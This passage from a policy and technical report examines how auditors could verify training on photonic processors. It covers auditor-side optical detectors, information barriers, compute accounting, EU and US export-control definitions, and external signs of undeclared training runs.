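Zero-knowledge proofs could still help when combined with signed readings. The operator could prove that a certified converter signed the secret readings and that the arithmetic based on them was correct. The auditor would then learn where the digital values came from without seeing them.

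### A detector for the auditor

The most direct solution is to give the auditor some of the light. The design below is a proposal based on the Stanford chip's optical taps, and its figures are calculations. A passive splitter after each tap would send 90% of the tapped light to the operator's detector and 10% to the auditor's. Both detectors would measure the same light at the same time.

If the operator recorded a sum power of 1.01 when the true value was 0.01, the auditor's detector would show the difference immediately. It would also reveal simulated readings that differed from the real light. Laser fluctuations, drift and stray heat would affect both detectors equally, so they would not make the readings disagree. If both detectors had random errors of 1% in each power, their values for the −0.30 gradient would typically differ by about 0.003. This is as precise as an immediate replay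 on the same chip, but the auditor would be observing the original step and training would not have to stop.

The detector would not show what data the light encoded. If the operator sent in a forbidden example, both detectors would give matching, genuine readings. The auditor would still have to compare those readings with a replay of the declared example, but the operator could no longer invent numbers to pass the comparison. A badly calibrated tap would also distort both detectors' readings in the same way.

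The extra splitter would take no more light from the mesh, because it would divide light the tap had already removed. The taps are a greater concern in a large mesh. If light passed 64 of the Stanford chip's 3% taps in a row, only 14% would remain. With 0.1% taps, 94% would remain. If 1 milliwatt entered a 64-channel mesh and spread evenly, the auditor's detector at a 0.1% tap would receive about 1.6 billionths of a watt. That is about 12,000 photons in a microsecond, and random variation in their number would cause an error of about 0.9%. In a nanosecond, only about 12 photons would arrive, too few for a useful reading. The splitter would raise the operator's own random error by about 5% at most.

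The auditor's detectors would be a greater burden than the light diverted to them. A full set for a 64-channel mesh would add 4,096 splitters and 4,096 detectors per layer. If the chip sent its tapped light upward through gratings, as the Stanford chip does, one partly reflecting mirror could instead direct a share of it to the auditor's camera. But at one millisecond per exposure, the 30 million passes in the earlier example would need more than eight hours of exposure, which is too long for a fast chip.

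The auditor could instead use optical switches to connect 64 detectors to taps chosen at random for each step, and the operator must not know the choice in advance. If 10% of the readings in a step were false, the detectors would cover at least one false reading 99.9% of the time. If 1% were false, the chance would be 47% in one step and 99.8% over ten steps. An auditor who relies on the random-direction test could use 64 fixed detectors at the final outputs, since that test requires independently measuring only the loss, not each gradient.

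The splitters and detectors would need seals to stop the operator from directing other light into them, and they would be harder to inspect than fiber splitters. In the Stanford chip's couplers, the gap between neighboring waveguides is only 300 nanometers, so the auditor might have to examine sample chips in a laboratory and rely on fingerprints to identify the chip in use.

### Keeping the operator's settings secret

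An operator would have good reason to object to this detector, because an auditor with enough tap readings could reconstruct much of the trained network. The way light divides at an MZI reveals the phase, but not its sign. Limiting the auditor to 64 taps at a time would not protect the operator for long. After 300 random selections, the auditor would have seen about 99% of the taps.

Researchers in nuclear disarmament have faced a similar conflict. An inspector may want to confirm that an object is a warhead, but the radiation measurements that would prove it also reveal secrets about the design. An information barrier is a system that analyzes the measurements and shows the inspector only the conclusion. Cankaya describes one called CIVET:

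1. A detector measures the radiation from the warhead.
2. Software that both sides helped to develop analyzes the data on simple hardware that both can inspect.
3. The inspector receives a yes-or-no answer and never sees the measurements.

A photonic barrier could compare the auditor's reading with the operator's committed one and report only whether they agree within the tolerance. Fairly basic hardware could do this. But Cankaya notes that after three decades of work, researchers have not built electronics that rival states both trust, except for extremely simple chips. It may be safer for each side to supply its own comparison device, with nothing released until the two devices' answers match.

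The operator also needs to know that the auditor's device is not sending out secrets. In Cankaya's design, a splitter gives the operator a copy of every outgoing message, and operator-controlled equipment receives and resends the message, which removes signals hidden in the light or its timing. For network data, the operator can recompute each outgoing hash. It could not recompute hashes of the auditor's optical readings, because its detector and the auditor's have different noise and therefore produce different digits.

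A yes-or-no answer largely avoids this problem. The device could still leak one bit at a time by reporting false disagreements, so Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on faults. With one answer per training step, a run of 10,000 steps could leak at most 10,000 bits. That is less than 2% of the about 655,000 bits needed to store the settings of ten layers at 16 bits per phase shifter.

### The all-analog update

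The all-analog update depends on the auditor's detector more than any other design does, because its gradient exists only as a voltage and never reaches the processor. That leaves no digital reading for a converter to sign, a TEE to protect, or a zero-knowledge proof to use as a committed input. A sealed enclosure could protect the circuit, but it would still need a converter to produce evidence for the auditor.

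With a splitter ahead of the feedback circuit, the auditor could measure the sum and difference powers without interrupting the update. The auditor would also see the light for each training example separately, even if the operator's circuit combined several examples into one update.

If the auditor had a detector at every tap and the operator used plain gradient descent, the auditor could add up the measured gradients to estimate how far each phase had moved. With 1% random errors in the powers and a step size of 0.1, the estimate for a phase with gradients of about −0.30 would be off by about 0.03 radians, or 1.7 degrees, after 10,000 steps. A constant error in the splitter ratio would add to that, so the auditor would want to check some settings directly occasionally.

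This would bring back some of the converters that the all-analog design was meant to avoid. Measuring 64 taps at a time would require only one sixty-fourth as many conversions, but the auditor could then only check samples of the gradients, not follow every phase. The splitters have to be built into the chip, so the operator and the auditor would need to agree on them before it is manufactured.

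## Ruling out undeclared training

Detectors inside a chip show an auditor only the light that passed through that chip. The operator could have trained a forbidden network on a second photonic chip in another building, or on ordinary processors, and every replay of the declared run would still match. With fast equipment, the operator could use the same chip, loading a second network between two declared steps and then restoring the first.

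### Accounting for chip time

Compute accounting tackles this problem by elimination. Scher and Thiergart apply it to digital data centers, and a photonic version might have four steps:

1. The operator lists every photonic processor it owns, and the auditor checks the list.
2. The auditor calculates the most work those processors could have done in the period.
3. The auditor subtracts the work it has verified and the hours when the processors were provably idle.
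4. The auditor compares the remainder with the smallest run that would break the rules.

Suppose an operator has 1,000 copies of the lithium niobate core, which gives 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. The auditor verifies 600,000 hours of declared work and confirms that the lasers were off for another 90,000. At the core's stated peak of 51.2 trillion operations per second, the remaining 30,000 hours allow at most 5.5 × 10²¹ operations. If the rules concern runs above 10²⁵ operations, the auditor can rule out a violation on these chips, because the unexplained hours allow only about 1/1,800 of that number.

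A small run, such as the earlier example of 30 million passes through a mesh, would need only 0.6 milliseconds of light at 50 billion inputs per second. Heaters and electronics would make it take considerably longer, but no realistic accounting could rule it out. Compute accounting therefore suits rules about very large runs, but gives little protection against a short run that adds a forbidden skill to an existing network.

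The method also depends on a complete list of chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret data centers, partly because developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites. They add that whistleblower programs and interviews would probably be effective and have strong precedents. These may be especially useful here because calibrating a hidden photonic cluster would require people with unusual skills.

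### Counting operations in light

A digital chip leaves traces that an auditor can count. Nvidia's H100, for example, has internal counters for floating-point arithmetic operations, instructions and memory accesses, although Ansari considers them weak evidence against a determined cheat because firmware can access them. An optical mesh multiplies whenever light passes through it, without executing instructions, so the number of operations depends on how often the inputs change, how many channels the mesh has and how many passes each training step takes.

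For the lithium niobate core, *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* gives the peak rate as

4 × 16² × 50 billion = 51.2 trillion operations per second.

The 16² is the number of weights, and 50 billion is the number of times the inputs can change each second. The factor of 4 comes from using two wavelengths in parallel and conventionally counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations.

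The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for training a general-purpose model. One core at peak speed would take about 6,200 years to reach it. Finishing in 90 days would take about 25,000 cores, all working without a pause. (These and the other estimates in this section are calculations from the published figures.)

This simple estimate could be wrong in either direction. The two wavelengths together represent one signed number, so an auditor who counts only useful arithmetic would halve the rate and double the number of cores. The modulators set the limit of 50 billion a second, but in the accuracy tests the electronics sampled only a million times a second, which is 50,000 times slower. On the other hand, the researchers measured how the weights respond to seven pairs of wavelengths. If an operator could use all seven at once, with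 the extra lasers, modulators and detectors needed, the same array of weights might do seven times as much work.

To set an upper limit, the auditor therefore needs to list the lasers, modulators and converters as well as the photonic chips, because the same chip can be slow or fast depending on what the operator connects to it.

The operations in three-pass training on a mesh can be counted in two ways. The first counts arithmetic on the optical fields. Each field has an amplitude and a phase, so multiplying two fields and adding the result to a third takes eight ordinary operations instead of two. One pass through a 64-channel mesh therefore counts as about 33,000 operations, and three passes count as about 98,000. The second uses a common rule of thumb for digital training, six operations per adjustable parameter for each training example, which gives about 25,000 for the same mesh. The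 auditor and the operator should agree on one method beforehand, because the fourfold difference could determine whether a run exceeds a threshold.

### What the rules cover

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model above the compute threshold counts as having high-impact capabilities, and its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act defines a floating-point operation in terms of the number format that digital computers use. A strict reader could therefore count only the digital part of photonic training, because interfering light waves perform no such operations, while someone reading for the rule's purpose would also count the digital operations that the light replaces.

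The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines let developers estimate total training compute either from the hardware (number of chips, time, peak speed and the share of that speed achieved) or from the model's structure. Both methods could work for photonic training if the parties agree on how to count. But the EU relies on developers to report their own figures, and according to Ansari, it has no independent technical means of checking them for any kind of chip.

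US export controls on advanced AI chips initially covered photonics explicitly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which introduced these controls in October 2022, included a separate test for analog computing units and listed units "using photonics or non-linear optics" among its examples. A chip reached the limit if it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips and its trillions of operations per second, multiplied by 8, was at least 4,800.

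Under the rule, an output that depended on N inputs took 2N − 1 operations, and each adjustable weight counted as an input. Each output of the lithium niobate core depends on 16 inputs and 16 weights, so N is 32 and each output takes 63 operations. With 16 outputs that change 50 billion times a second, the total is 50.4 trillion operations per second, close to the researchers' own figure. The score is about 403, less than a tenth of the limit.

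A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the four original tests, including the analog one, with what the bureau called simplified tests. These took effect on November 17, 2023, and apply to integrated circuits with one or more "digital processing units". Export Compliance Daily quotes the bureau as saying that the new paragraphs expand the scope of control. They did so for many digital chips, but the new wording looks narrower for photonic chips.

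The same phrase appears in the February 2025 version, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). On a plain reading, a mesh that multiplies with light is not a digital processing unit. The rule could still be read to cover one, because its examples include neural processors and in-memory processors, some of which compute with analog signals, and because a photonic processor with converters at both ends receives and returns digital numbers. A powerful digital control chip in the same package could also fall under the rule by itself.

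One of the 2025 tests works poorly for photonic chips, even if its wording covers them. It divides a chip's performance by its area, but counts only the area of logic chips made with the three-dimensional transistors used in advanced factories. A purely optical chip has no such area, so the result is undefined.

Export-control lists also contain an older term, "optical computer". Law Insider's *Optical computer definition* describes a machine that represents data with light and has logic elements made of directly coupled optical devices. This definition may exclude most current designs, which convert light into electrical signals between layers.

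For now the wording makes little difference, because the lithium niobate core would score only about 410 under the 2025 formula at 8 bits per number. But a 64-channel version with the same input rate would do 819 trillion operations per second and score about 6,550. A digital chip with that score would need an export license for any destination, while the photonic chip's status would be open to dispute.

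### Signs outside the chip

An auditor who suspects that the list of chips is incomplete needs other evidence. Auditors can detect large digital training runs mainly by their electricity use. Training the language model BLOOM took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari, or 150 kilowatts on average. Infrared cameras can also detect the heat of undeclared data centers.

Photonic hardware would weaken both signs if it became as efficient as its developers hope. The modulators in one lithium niobate core draw an estimated 1.07 watts at full speed, so the modulators in 25,000 cores would draw about 27 kilowatts, less than a fifth of BLOOM's average. This estimate excludes lasers, driver circuits, converters and memory, which could easily use more power than the modulators. A real cluster might still be conspicuous, but no one has built one to measure.

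An auditor with a power meter would also have trouble telling training from ordinary use. Reprogramming all 256 weights of the core takes about 92 trillionths of a joule, so even a million updates a second would add less than a ten-thousandth of a watt. In a mesh with heaters, the heaters draw power to hold their settings even when no light is passing through. Software can recognize AI training on digital clusters with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use, network traffic and processor activity, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. The software would also need new training data from photonic machines, and few of those machines exist to collect it from.

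A photonic processor cannot compute with its laser off, so an auditor could seal or meter a known chip's laser supply to confirm its idle hours. Tracking laser purchases would help much less in finding hidden chips, because the core uses wavelengths around 1,550 nanometers, which are also standard in telecommunications.

The supply of optical chips may be hard to monitor. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, and this concentration makes digital chips relatively easy to track. The lithium niobate core, however, came from a laboratory in China that used its own process to write the patterns with a laser on 4-inch wafers, so an inspector at TSMC would not have seen it.

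The electronics around the optics look more promising. Each core has 32 fast input modulators, and each modulator needs its own converter, so a cluster of 25,000 cores would need 800,000 converters, not counting those that read the outputs. At 8 bits per number, each core would have to receive 800 gigabytes of data per second to stay busy. Orders for so many fast converters and the memory to supply that data would be hard to hide, and the parts come from an electronics industry that governments already watch.

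This sign would weaken as the arrays grew. A 64-channel array needs four times as many modulators as a 16-channel one but does 16 times as much arithmetic, so the same training run would require about 200,000 input converters instead of the 800,000 needed with 16-channel arrays.

Network traffic is also useful because processors that train one network together have to exchange results, and in current designs those results travel between machines as digital data. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the data that can leave a group of chips, so that the group can still answer text queries but cannot efficiently join a larger training run. The limit would work in much the same way with photonic chips, but it would not stop a run small enough to fit inside one group. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that bandwidth monitors and power meters could be added to existing hardware within tamper-detecting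 cases, but that neither can show what a chip computed.

Training a mesh with the three-pass method requires sending light in from the output side, which ordinary use does not. An auditor could seal the ports used for this on any chip that the operator declares for ordinary use only. This would not stop an operator from training by nudging the phase shifters and watching the outputs, or from using a design like the lithium niobate core, which sends its error signals in through the normal inputs.

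The other sign is the pattern of weight changes. A small array runs a large network by loading one block of weights after another. In ordinary use, it reloads the same blocks unchanged, whereas during training each block is slightly different when it is reloaded. A device on the control cables could check for these changes, perhaps as one task of a guarantee processor like the one in FlexHEG. It would have to allow for some language-model calculations in which both factors the chip multiplies come from the data, so the loaded values can change without training.

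### Photonic processors in late 2026

The largest published photonic processors run networks that were already trained. In their May 2026 review, Qin and colleagues describe a 64 × 64 accelerator with more than 16,000 components and a processor with four 128 × 128 cores. The four-core processor reaches 65.5 trillion operations per second and runs well-known image and language models with nearly the precision of electronic hardware. A third system, Taichi, links several chips into a network of almost 14 million artificial neurons.

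Chips that train are far behind. Qin and colleagues mention one lithium niobate device that can both train models and run them, at 120 billion operations per second, about 1/550 the speed of the four-core processor. The newer lithium niobate core has a much higher rated speed, but its training run on the exclusive-or problem required only about 3.6 million operations. In its larger demonstration, the core ran a small language model, with its weights already fixed, to sort news articles into four categories. It classified 90.5% of 200 test articles correctly, compared with 93.0% for the electronic version.

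Qin and colleagues list five remaining challenges: converting efficiently between electrical signals and light, doing more calculations in parallel, fitting more components on a chip, reprogramming the chips, and making them robust to errors. Several of these affect training more than ordinary use, because training changes the weights constantly.

China is investing in photonic computing. The Shanghai Key Laboratory of Integrated Photonic Computing Chips and Systems opened at Shanghai Jiao Tong University on June 10, 2026 (Jiang, 2026, *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI*). It will work on chip architectures, optical components, integrating photonics with silicon, algorithms and commercial uses. Its director, Zou Weiwen, called photonic computing an important route to more computing power, but said fundamental scientific problems keep the chips from reaching their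 theoretical performance.

*China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) describes the laboratory as a joint project with Lightelligence, a Shanghai company that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in April 2026. Lightelligence claims to be the first company to deploy hybrid optical and electronic computing on a large scale. Both articles present photonics as a possible way around US restrictions, but neither reports any plan to train networks by measuring gradients in the chip.

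### How soon oversight would matter

There is a good case for ignoring undeclared photonic training for now. The exclusive-or run would need about 3 × 10¹⁸ times as much computation to reach the European threshold. The computing power used to train leading digital models has doubled about every six months, and at that pace photonic training would take around 31 years to reach today's threshold. In the meantime, someone who wanted to hide a training run would find ordinary chips cheaper and better understood. Those chips may also be getting easier to obtain. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 allows case-by-case review of licenses to export some advanced chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, if the applicant meets certain conditions.

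But the 31-year figure assumes steady growth from a tiny experiment, and the hardware is already well ahead of the experiments. If the lithium niobate core could train at its rated speed, one day of training would exceed the exclusive-or run by a factor of about a trillion. Progress could come in large jumps once someone solves the problems of precision and control.

Oversight would also take a long time to prepare. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop meters that count a chip's operations, and another four years to deploy them widely. Photonic chips would need the auditor's splitters built in from the start. If regulators waited until photonic training was competitive, the first generation of capable chips would probably have neither meters nor splitters, and some would come from factories nobody was tracking.

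Photonic training seems too far from dangerous scale to justify inspections of its own, but some preparation would take little effort. Regulators could decide how to count optical operations, restore a test for analog chips to the export rules, and include photonic processors in any register of AI hardware. They could also track fast converters, which would help with other kinds of analog computing even if photonic training never becomes practical.
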